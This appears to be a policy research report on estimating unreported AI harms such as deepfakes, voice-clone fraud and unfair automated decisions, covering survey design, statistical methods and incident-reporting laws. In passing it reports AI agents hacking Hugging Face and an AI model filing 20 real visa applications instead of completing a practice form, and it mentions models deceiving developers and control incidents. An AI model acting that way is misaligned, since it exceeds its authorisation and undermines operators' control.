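The phrase "looks like you" covers fakes that a respondent might not regard as pictures "of" her. The word "made" covers images that nobody has shared, which the Australian question left out. The question refers to the date of discovery because the victim usually knows it but may not know when someone made the image. It leaves out words such as "abuse" and "deepfake" because "abuse" might put off people who do not see themselves as abused, and "deepfake" might put off people who do not know the term.

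The second is about fraud.

> Since 1 January, have you paid money or given personal details to someone who turned out not to be who they seemed? It might have been a voice on the phone, a person in a video, someone you met online or a famous person in an advertisement.

The examples in this question help respondents remember incidents, as the short lists in the NCVS do. The wording attributes the deception to the other person, whereas "Have you been fooled by a scam?" would invite shame. The question will still miss a man who believes that the woman he sends money to is real.

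The third deals with decisions.

> Since 1 January, has an employer, lender, landlord or public office refused you something, stopped a payment or accused you of something, when you thought this was wrong or nobody explained why?

Many people will say yes, and in most cases AI may have played no part. The question is deliberately broad because respondents cannot tell which decisions were automated. The researchers would ask each person who says yes for permission to contact the organisation and find out whether software scored or ranked the case. Some organisations will refuse or will not know, and the results should list those cases as unknown, not as decisions without AI. The question also misses anyone who accepted an unfair refusal as fair, so the researchers could check a random sample of ordinary refusals.

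After each yes, respondents would describe the event in a few sentences, as in the incident reports that Fisher and colleagues used. This second stage is essential for rare harms. Suppose that 50 people in a sample of 10,000 are victims of a sexual deepfake and all say yes, while 1% of the other 9,950 say yes by mistake. About two-thirds of the roughly 150 yes answers would be wrong.

AI comes in only with the fourth question.

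> As far as you know, did anyone use AI or another computer program to make the picture, voice or message, or to help make the decision? How do you know?

The first part would offer the answers yes, no and don't know. The Australian study counted uncertain victims as cases without AI, so the researchers would report the three answers separately. In the second part, respondents could say whether their answer came from an official notice, someone who investigated, something they noticed or a guess. A bank's finding that a voice was cloned deserves more weight than a hunch. This question measures what people believe, so the organisations' records would take precedence over it for the decisions in the third question.

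The fifth question measures disclosure.

> Whom have you told about this? If there is anyone you thought of telling but did not, what stopped you?

The first list would include friends and relatives, the platform, a bank, the police and a journalist, because a database is far more likely to receive a story from the police or a journalist than from a friend. The list of reasons would include embarrassment, fear of blame, not knowing where to go, doubt that anyone could help, and thinking it was not serious. The reasons would appear in random order, since people tend to pick the first ones they see. Together with the fourth question, the answers would show whether people who recognise AI are more likely to report a harm, which the earlier surveys of AI awareness could not do. If they are not, that would count against the idea that low awareness keeps victims silent.

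Before a national survey, researchers could test the questions on people whose experience they can verify, as in San Jose. They might recruit 200 people whom a bank or the police had identified as victims of voice cloning, and 200 victims of telephone fraud by human impostors. If 140 of the first group (70%) mentioned the fraud but only 35 of those (25%) attributed it to AI, the survey would be finding most of these victims but usually missing the role of AI. The second group would show how often people blame AI for fraud committed by a human. Somebody would already have detected the fraud in all 400 cases, so the test would probably make the questions look better than they are.

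## Statistical methods for estimating unreported harm

A survey of victims can estimate the chance that a harm is recorded in an incident database, which researchers can then use to estimate the total number of harms from the number of records. They can also estimate the missing cases from the overlap between two lists of incidents, or from the number of people who separately report the same event. If shame distorts the survey results, they can ask questions in a way that hides each person's answer. Statisticians developed these methods for other problems, such as estimating unreported slavery and fallen trees, and each works only under assumptions that may not hold for AI harms.

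### Dividing records by an inclusion probability

Inverse weighting turns round the formula that links harms to records. If $R$ is the number of records and $\pi$ the inclusion probability, the estimated number of harms is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{R}{\pi}.$$

With 100 records and a 10% probability $\pi$ that a harm is recorded, each record stands for ten harms and the estimate is 1,000. But surveys can rarely estimate $\pi$ that precisely. If the survey estimate ranges from 5% to 20%, the 100 records imply between 100 ÷ 0.20 = 500 and 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 harms.

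The two bounds, 500 and 2,000 harms, are easier to defend than any single number between them. The midpoint of the reporting probabilities, 12.5%, gives 800 harms, while the midpoint of the harms is 1,250, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either. An official who sees only "800" can't know that 2,000 fits the data just as well. The FTC's low and high estimates of older Americans' fraud losses are bounds of this kind.

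Bounds on the totals can still show which harm is more common. Suppose a database has 100 records each of crashes and scams, and includes an estimated 8% to 12% of all crashes and 0.05% to 0.2% of all scams. That implies 833 to 1,250 crashes and 50,000 to 200,000 scams, so scams are clearly more common. Sometimes the range is too wide to support a ranking. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the range that experts find plausible spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as 500 to 60,000.

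The reporting probability must also be estimated for the same kind of harm as the records. Mengesha and colleagues show how hard this is when they apply inverse weighting to complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 62,000 such complaints in 2025. Using Anderson's complaint rate of 4.8%, the team multiplied that number by about 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims.

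But many of the victims in Anderson's surveys had lost about $100, while the cryptocurrency complaints average more than $115,000 each. People who lose that much may be far more likely to complain, in which case the estimate of 1.24 million victims is much too high. Counting only the complaints that mentioned AI gives the earlier figure of about 92,000 victims, a thirteenth as many. A more accurate complaint rate would not close the gap between the two figures, because the gap comes from not knowing which frauds used AI. Mengesha and colleagues rate their own confidence as low and do not use the figure to classify the trend.

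Directly measuring the inclusion probability of a news-based database is even harder. Suppose researchers interview 500 victims, search AIID for their cases with their permission and find none. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the probability is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. If the database held 100 records, the estimated number of harms would be at least about 16,700, with no upper limit.

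Researchers can also use a random survey that finds 500 victims to estimate the national total without any database. Inverse weighting is more useful between surveys, when they can apply the last known probability of reporting to new records, provided it hasn't changed.

If the probability of inclusion differs between groups, each group's record count must be divided by its own probability. In the earlier invented example of sexual deepfakes, there were 20 records of public figures, with an inclusion probability of 20%, and 10 of other people, with a probability of 0.1%. This gives estimates of 100 public figures and 10,000 others. The second estimate is fragile because each extra record, even a false allegation, would add 1,000 victims. The method fails for a group with no chance of inclusion, because it has no records to divide.

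### Using the overlap between two lists

Capture-recapture, also called multiple systems estimation, does not need a known inclusion probability. It needs two lists of the same kind of case and a count of the cases on both. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The first list then contains 30 of the 150 cases on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all other cases, the total is 200 ÷ 0.20 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different cases, so 680 are missing from both. Even if every assumption holds, an estimate based on 30 shared cases could be off by nearly 300 in either direction by chance.

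The estimate depends on the assumption that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this assumption. With lists of 200 and 150 cases, if shared news sources raised the overlap from 30 to 100, the estimate would fall to 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. The lists would contain 250 different cases between them, so only 50 would seem to be missing, and a researcher could easily mistake this for good coverage.

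Mistakes in matching, by contrast, usually raise the estimate. If the researcher recognised only 20 of the 30 shared cases, perhaps because the two databases used different titles and dates, the estimate would rise to 1,500.

Differences in visibility can also lower the estimate, even when the lists are compiled independently. Suppose 100 public figures each have a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 4,000 other victims each have a 5% chance. Each list would then have about 250 people, with about 35 in common, which gives an estimate of 1,786 instead of 4,100. The estimate is too low because the easily noticed cases often appear on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

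Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that, with two lists, this kind of variation between individuals always biases the estimate downwards in large samples. In one of their examples, the lists together contain 20% of the population and the estimate is five-ninths of the true number. Splitting the cases into groups corrects the error if the groups are known. Researchers can separate public figures from other people, but they cannot group victims by how ashamed they were because the lists do not record it.

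Some harms have no chance of entering either list. If there were 5,000 more victims who told no one and whose cases nobody discovered, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 1,000.

### Slavery in the UK

The method's best-known use on a stigmatised harm is a British study of human trafficking. In 2013 the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014), then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry), set out to estimate how many others there were. He gives several reasons why victims stay hidden, including fear, shame and not seeing themselves as victims of exploitation.

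The known cases came from local authorities, charities, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies and the public. Silverman combined the two law enforcement sources, which left five lists. Only 221 people, or 8%, were on more than one. He estimated from the overlaps that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in total, so the authorities knew of roughly 20% to 30%.

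With more than two lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them. People known to a local authority were more likely to also be known to charities and the police, probably because these bodies refer cases to one another. People reported by the public were less likely to be on most other lists, perhaps because these tips often lacked the details needed for a match. Silverman included both patterns in his model and called his conclusions tentative.

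The estimate became part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015, but it also drew strong criticism. *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019) tested the procedure on simulated data, where the right answer is known. Silverman's model assumes that the lists do not influence one another unless the data give statistically significant evidence that they do. The simulations showed that choosing the model this way makes the result look much more precise than it is, even if the initial assumption is sound. The critics consider the whole procedure unsound if that assumption is wrong, and they conclude that it is unsuitable for counting potential victims of slavery.

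Binette and Steorts also found the British figure sensitive to technical choices. A later version of the method gave a range of 10,000–15,000, but this widened to 10,000–30,000 when they slightly tightened the threshold for including links between lists. Silverman later acknowledged, in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers.

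Binette and Steorts got a more favourable result when they tested the method on people already known to the authorities. They treated everyone on one list as a population of known size, then estimated that size using only the other lists. For example, 94 people were on the British local authorities' list, and the method had to estimate that number from the 40 who were also on at least one other list. Across 11 such tests with British, Dutch and Australian data, the estimates tended to be fairly close but too low, with a median shortfall of about 14% to 40% depending on the version of the method.

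However, the test has the same weakness as the San Jose interviews with known crime victims. Everyone in it had already come to somebody's attention, so it can't show how well the method counts people who are much harder to find. More data of the same kind would not help, because the lists contain no information about how people missing from every list differ from those on at least one.

The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by University of Nottingham researchers, still recommends the method as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate slavery of all kinds in the UK. Estimates using other methods and definitions range from 8,300 to 136,000 people.

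But nobody has repeated the British estimate, partly because the Home Office now merges referrals of the same person into one record and loses the information on which organisations made them. To allow capture-recapture estimates, an incident database should therefore remove duplicates from its totals but keep the source of each report.

### Applying it to AI incident databases

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite epidemiological work on the method but do not use it.

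Much of the tedious preparation has already been done, though. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched records across AIID, AIAAIC and AIM for *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. They removed hazards and duplicates and treated an event and its later lawsuits as one incident. That left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 were in AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 were only in AIM.

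An estimate also requires the number of incidents that AIM shares with the other two databases, and the result depends strongly on that number. With a hypothetical overlap of 500, AIM would have 6,629 incidents in all, and the estimated total would be 2,872 × 6,629 ÷ 500, or about 38,000. With a hypothetical overlap of 2,000, AIM would have 8,129 incidents, and the estimated total would be about 11,700.

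At best, capture-recapture would estimate how many publicised incidents the databases missed, so neither total would be an estimate of all AI harm. Paeth and colleagues note that the three databases index similar public reports, and Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of AIID and AIM overlap substantially. A harm that never became public has almost no chance of entering any of the databases. The estimate would help to measure the capture filter, but, like the records, it would omit victims who stayed silent or never suspected AI.

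Company disclosures would make a poor second list. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that they had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

For sexual deepfakes, researchers might do better with lists from the police, a helpline and a platform that removes such images, all for the same country and year. The platform's list matters most because its moderators can find a fake without a complaint from the victim, which gives at least some victims who don't report a chance of being counted. But the helpline probably refers callers to the police, which would make the overlap between their lists too large, and images that stay on the maker's computer would not appear on any list. The organisations would also have to match cases without revealing who had asked for help in confidence.

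### Counting repeated reports of one event

When a tree falls across a pavement, several people may report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use these duplicates to estimate how quickly residents report problems, without knowing when the problems began. The first report establishes that the problem exists. The reports that follow, up to the time when the city inspects it, show how often people report a problem of this kind. If problem $i$ receives $M_i$ further reports during $t_i$ days, the estimated reporting rate is

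$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i t_i},$$

and the average delay before the first report is $1/\hat{\lambda}$.

Suppose 100 fallen branches receive 50 further reports after their first, over a combined 500 days. Each branch is then reported at a rate of 0.1 times a day, so the average delay before a first report is ten days. To estimate how many branches nobody reported, a researcher must also know how long branches stayed on the ground. If each lay for 20 days, the chance of no report would be $e^{-0.1 \times 20}$, or 13.5%, and the 100 reported branches would imply about 116 in total.

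Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees from New Yorkers between 2017 and 2020. For a hazardous tree of the same size, condition and risk, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, the delays were 111 and 221 days. A raw count of requests could therefore make Queens appear to have fewer problems.

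Residents also reported faster in areas with more graduates, higher incomes and more white people. The link with education was small, with a reporting rate about 4% higher when the share of graduates was one standard deviation higher. That is consistent with some effect of literacy in the broad sense, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that education causes faster reporting. Trust in the city government could also play a part.

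The formula is valid only if people report independently and at a steady rate. Liu and colleagues removed repeat calls by the same person, and they had to extend the model because so many problems received no second report. They consider the method suitable for public problems such as potholes, but not for private ones such as bed bugs in a flat, where the few people who know probably talk to one another.

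AIID also keeps several reports for many incidents, but the method would greatly underestimate how many incidents it has missed. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied had an average of 4.9 reports each. If reports arrived independently and at the same rate for every incident, that average would mean that fewer than 1% of incidents had no report, and that AIID had missed only about seven in its entire history. Yet AIID contains at most about a tenth of the self-driving car crashes that companies reported in California.

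The calculation fails because reports in AIID aren't independent. Newspapers follow one another's stories, and a single contributor often submits many of an incident's reports. Extra reports also don't help estimate harms that never became public. For example, someone who receives a call in a cloned voice may be the only person who could report it, so if she says nothing, the call may never be recorded.

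The method could work for AI harms that many strangers see. A deepfake advertisement might reach a million people, any of whom can flag it. The platform could compare the number of flags per million views that English and Bengali deepfake advertisements receive before they are removed. A lower rate in Bengali would suggest that viewers were slower to recognise the fakes or less willing to report them, though flag counts alone would not show which.

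### Questions that hide individual answers

Indirect questioning lets researchers estimate how common an experience is without learning who has had it. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first version of one such method, randomised response, in 1965. In a simple modern form, each person tosses a coin that the interviewer can't see. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a yes doesn't show whether that person has had the experience.

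If a share $h$ of people have suffered the harm and everyone follows the rules, the share who say yes is $y = 0.5 + 0.5h$, so

$$\hat{h} = 2y - 1.$$

If 540 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 8%. The coin flip protects privacy, but it adds random noise that makes the estimate much less precise. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, compared with less than two for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. For a harm as rare as the AI-made sexual images in UNICEF's surveys, which affected 2% of children on average, a sample of 1,000 would be too small to give a useful estimate.

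The method also fails if people break the rules. Someone who has never had a sexual deepfake made of her may refuse to say yes when the coin comes up heads. If 5% of people in the example always said no, the share of yes answers would fall from 54% to 51.3%, and the estimate from 8% to 2.6%. People who read poorly may find the instructions especially confusing, so the method could work worse for them than a plain question.

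A list experiment is easier to answer. Researchers show a random half of the sample four harmless statements, such as "I moved house this year", and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The other half see the same four and a fifth about the sensitive harm. The estimated share of victims is the difference between the two averages:

$$\hat{h} = \bar{x}_{\text{five statements}} - \bar{x}_{\text{four statements}}.$$

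If the averages are 1.98 and 1.90, the estimate is again 8%. The estimate is valid only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others. The method also exposes anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. List experiments are also imprecise. If the number of true statements typically varies by about one from person to person, even 2,000 people in each half would leave a margin of error of about six percentage points.

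Questions about acquaintances, known as the network scale-up method, ask people how many others they know and how many of those are victims. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review traces the idea to attempts to count the dead after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico. The estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\text{victims known to respondents}}{\text{all people known to respondents}} \times \text{population}.$$

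If 1,000 adults know 200 people each and report 400 victims among them, the share is 400 ÷ 200,000, or 0.2%. In a population of 50 million, that would be 100,000 victims. A project in the Philippines asked such questions in 3,600 household interviews about trafficking for online child sexual abuse, then used a statistical model to extend the results to the whole country. It estimated that there were about 471,000 child victims.

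Respondents don't have to admit to anything about themselves, and a modest sample covers a great many people. But they must know what happened to their acquaintances. People usually know if an acquaintance died in an earthquake, whereas victims of a sexual deepfake often tell only a close friend, or nobody. Shame therefore still lowers the estimate. If only a quarter of the people who know a victim also know about the harm, the 100,000 in the example should be 400,000.

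None of these techniques can make up for low awareness of AI, because they only make it safer to answer truthfully. Suppose fraudsters have used a cloned voice on 8% of adults, but only a quarter of those adults realise it. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey question about cloned voices would produce an estimate of 2%. It would be better to ask indirectly about the fraud and use other evidence to estimate the share that involved AI.

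### Which methods handle shame and low awareness

That other evidence could come from the test proposed earlier, in which researchers interview fraud victims whose cases a bank or the police have checked. Let $s$ be the share of cloned-voice victims who blame AI, and $f$ the share of human impostors' victims who wrongly do so. If a share $q$ of fraud victims in a national survey blame AI, the estimated share of frauds that really used it is

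$$\hat{a} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With invented values of 25% for $s$, 5% for $f$ and 9% for $q$, AI's estimated share is (9 − 5) ÷ (25 − 5) = 20%. The survey answers alone would have put it at 9%. This method is inverse weighting with an allowance for false alarms, and it assumes that victims in the test recognise AI as well as those in the national survey do.

| Method | Handles shame? | Handles low AI awareness? |
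|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting | Yes, if ashamed victims answer the survey honestly | Yes, but only with checked cases |
| Capture-recapture with news-based databases | No | No |
| Capture-recapture with police, helpline and platform lists | Partly, if a list includes victims who told nobody | No, unless someone checks each case for AI |
| Repeated reports | No, for private harms | Partly, for public harms, but mixed with willingness to report |
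| Randomised response and list experiments | Yes, with large samples and people who follow the rules | No |
| Questions about acquaintances | Partly, because victims must have told someone | No |

Only inverse weighting can correct for both stigma and low literacy. It needs two measurements from outside the incident database: a survey that ashamed victims trust and a set of cases in which an investigator has established whether AI was used.

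## Reporting laws, complaint channels and regular surveys

Governments can pay for the trusted surveys and checked cases that statistical corrections need. They can also reduce missing reports by requiring companies to report harms, giving victims safer ways to complain and requiring organisations to tell people when AI is being used. These measures address different reasons that harms go unrecorded, so adopting only one could produce more records but a worse picture of which harms are common.

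### Which harms companies must report

A reporting duty on companies can bring harms to light even when victims are silent or unaware. It is most useful for opaque decisions. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, but the company behind the software may be able to see that the software rejects women twice as often as men.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act creates such a duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, they must tell the national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

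Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the high-risk uses. The list covers software that screens job applicants, scores credit or decides who gets public benefits. It leaves out general chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools, so the reporting duty does not normally apply to sexual deepfakes or fraud.

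The duty also applies to very few systems so far. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union had postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update, gives late technical standards as one reason. When these rules apply, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An unfair hiring tool that went on sale in 2025 could therefore stay in use for years without its maker having to report anything.

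A single unfair decision will probably not trigger a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a loan refusal after an AI system wrongly scored the applicant as unreliable as an example of indirect harm. But a later paragraph limits reportable rights breaches to those that interfere with rights significantly and "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That concern is fair, but only someone who compares many decisions can detect a large-scale breach. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to monitor their systems but does not specify how to analyse the data. The Commission was due to issue guidance by August 2025, but no final version appears to have followed the draft.

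Chatbots can come under Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could qualify, but milder distress probably would not. The Commission's draft, which applies only to high-risk systems, counts a psychological illness as serious if it keeps a person from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning. By that standard, a teenager's growing loneliness would not count if they still went to school.

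Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies from marketing AI systems that are meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that readily make such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban may prevent harm, but it will produce few records, since makers of illegal "nudify" apps are unlikely to report themselves.

Three American state laws are narrower still, applying only to developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The other two states allow 72 hours and define the term in essentially the same way.

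California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes deaths or injuries that result from stolen models or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A romance scam or a fake nude falls far outside this definition. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and California officials said even that case fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

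In October 2026, a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a process for this (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. In a case that seems to fit this definition, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website.

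This definition depends on how the AI behaves, not on whether anyone is hurt. A voice-cloning tool that imitates a grandson for a fraudster is doing what its user tells it to, so the fraud doesn't count as a control incident, however much the victim loses.

The table applies these definitions to typical cases, though regulators and courts may interpret them differently.

| Harm | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois | US voluntary practices |
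|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | No | Unclear, possibly as a rights breach | No | No |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Chatbot-related distress | No, for general chatbots | Only death or serious harm to health | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Unfair automated decision | Only significant, large-scale breaches | Unclear | No | No |

Incident reports that companies file may never become public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. California's SB 53 does require an anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislature from 2027. Unless the details leak or a company publishes them, these reports will add nothing to AIID or AIM.

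### What companies can see, and what they will admit

An older American law shows how much a reporting duty can reveal about a stigmatised harm. Online companies that learn of sexual abuse images of children on their services, including AI-made ones, must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, whether or not a child complains. The center received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

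Bloomberg later reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it was collecting to train AI. The law does not oblige companies to search, so the count depends heavily on which companies choose to look, and the sevenfold jump in reports does not mean that abuse rose by the same amount.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are badly placed to observe incidents. They want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. This would help capture harms from a hiring tool built on an open model, but not from a man making sexual deepfakes on his own computer, because no company deploys the model he uses.

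Companies also have a reason to stay silent, similar to victims' fear of blame. Hoefer notes that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. GovAI, a think tank, recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and candid reports. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

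Employees sometimes reveal what their company will not, as Amazon's did with its recruiting tool. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared rules for advanced AI and found whistleblower protections in most of them, but not in the RAISE Act. These protections mostly concern dangerous models, so they may do little for an employee who knows that a benefits algorithm is unfair.

### Do safer channels bring more victims forward?

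The best long-run evidence on a stigmatised harm comes from the US armed forces. Since 2005, service members have been able to make a "restricted" report of a sexual assault, which gives them medical care and counselling without starting an investigation. The Department of Defense also surveys its personnel regularly, so it can estimate what share of victims report. About 7% of victims reported in 2006 and about 30% in 2018. The department made many other changes in those years, including more training and legal help for victims, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the confidential option. The share then fell to about 20% in 2021, though the survey used a different measure that year.

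Who receives the report may also matter. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report safety problems, but many feared that it would punish them for what they admitted. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year and now receives about 100,000 reports annually. Pilots who report also get some protection from penalties, so NASA's neutrality only partly explains the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main decisions in designing a system for AI.

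Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli tested plain language and messages meant to reduce stigma in an experiment with the US tax authority. They sent different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners, even after a first reminder. Simplifying the letter and form raised the share who claimed from about 14% to 23%. The stigma messages had no detectable effect.

That result is a reason to doubt that a kind sentence on a form will get more victims to report. But claiming money is much less shameful than describing a sexual image, and one line in a letter may not have changed how anyone felt. The experiment is better evidence that complicated forms put people off than that stigma doesn't matter.

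A victim's complaint may go unrecorded if the person at the desk does not write it down. Sandip Sukhtankar and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at 180 police stations in Madhya Pradesh, India. Officers at stations with new help desks for women registered more cases of violence against women, especially where female officers ran the desks. A reporting channel for AI harms would also need trained staff, since a victim may describe a "photo problem" without mentioning AI.

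None of these trials concerned AI, so the size of any effect on AI incident reports is unknown.

### From a helpline to a database

If a student calls a helpline about a fake nude, the helpline could, with her permission, add the case to an incident database even if no newspaper has covered it. The one-line record would give the month, the country, the kind of harm, her age group and the evidence that the image is fake, but not her name or the image itself. A random code would let the database recognise a second report of the same case from her school or the police without revealing who she is.

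This would help people who are willing to tell a helpline but not a journalist. It would still miss people who tell nobody or have never heard of the helpline. In UNICEF's surveys, not knowing where to go was a more common reason for silence than shame, so any such scheme needs publicity in schools and in the languages victims speak.

Parts of the system already exist. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own phone, without uploading the image. Participating platforms use the fingerprint to block copies. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive. If it did, thousands of private requests could be counted publicly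 without identifying anyone.

In the EU, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national authority, and the July amendments let the AI Office act on complaints about the systems it supervises. These channels are of little use to people who don't know that an AI system was involved.

Databases could make their own forms easier to use. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, tested the reporting process by submitting an incident to both AIID and AIAAIC, and found that neither offered any incentive to report. They recommend privacy protection, awareness campaigns and automated reporting from within AI applications. Their view that the public is largely unaware of the databases is plausible, but they infer it from the small number of submitters and did not survey the public. Matias and Zhang also call for infrastructure that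 makes reporting easier, and for strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They are mainly concerned with AI agents, but an easy-to-use, independent channel would also suit a victim who distrusts the company that harmed her.

### Telling people that AI was used

Notices that tell people when AI is being used address opacity, which a helpline cannot fix. Since August 2026, businesses in the EU have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Another duty matters more for victims of unfair decisions. Organisations will have to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, but the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027. Until then, people must rely mainly on data-protection law, whose strongest rules cover decisions made without meaningful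 human involvement.

New York's hiring law shows that a notice on a general careers page may change very little. The rejection letter is a better place for it. In two or three plain sentences, written in the language of the application, employers could tell the applicant that software scored her, name the tool and explain how to complain. Applicants with few digital skills would benefit most, because they would not have to look for the notice.

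The AI Act also has an article on AI literacy, but it will not do much for victims. As amended in July, it requires companies to support the AI literacy of their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, but not to teach the people those systems are used to judge.

Fraudsters will not send their victims a notice, so the nearest equivalent in the Act is its requirement that providers put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A bank could check a recording for a mark and tell the customer that the voice was synthetic. But criminals can remove marks or use tools that never add them, so the absence of a mark does not show that a voice was real.

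### How large a survey would have to be

If a new helpline or notice works, reports rise even when harm does not. A regular victimisation survey would show whether harm had risen too.

National statistics offices are the natural bodies to run a regular survey. They already have samples, trained interviewers and legal duties of confidentiality, and they have less to gain from a low figure than an AI regulator or an AI company does. They could also add questions to existing surveys. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics added questions on fraud to its national crime survey in 2017, and has used the same survey to ask about identity theft and school crime. It could add a few questions on sexual deepfakes and cloned voices.

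The main difficulty is that serious harms are rare. Suppose that 1% of adults discover a sexual deepfake of themselves in a year, and that a government wants an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. For a simple random sample in which everyone answers honestly, the number of respondents needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.002^2} \approx 9{,}500,$$

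where $p$ is the share of victims and $m$ the margin of error. Real surveys lose some precision because they sample people in clusters and weight the answers. If this raises the requirement by half, the survey needs about 14,300 respondents. If 40% of those invited take part, it must invite about 36,000 people.

Such a sample would contain about 143 victims. That is enough to estimate the share who told the police to within about eight percentage points, if the true share is 20%, but too few for fine comparisons between poor and rich victims, or between those who know a lot about AI and those who know little. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.3% between two surveys, each would need about 30,000 respondents, roughly the size of the yearly Crime Survey for England and Wales.

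Ideally, a country would add yearly questions to an existing survey of that size. If it needs a separate survey, it could reasonably run one every two years and combine several rounds to study small groups. If the questions have to change, it should randomly split one sample in half and give the old version to one half and the new version to the other, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics did in 2024.

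Surveys measure the rarest harms poorly. If one adult in 10,000 were a victim, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three victims. Auditors could better measure wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, or benefit refusals by an undisclosed algorithm, by examining a random sample of police files or benefit decisions.

### Data that platforms could publish

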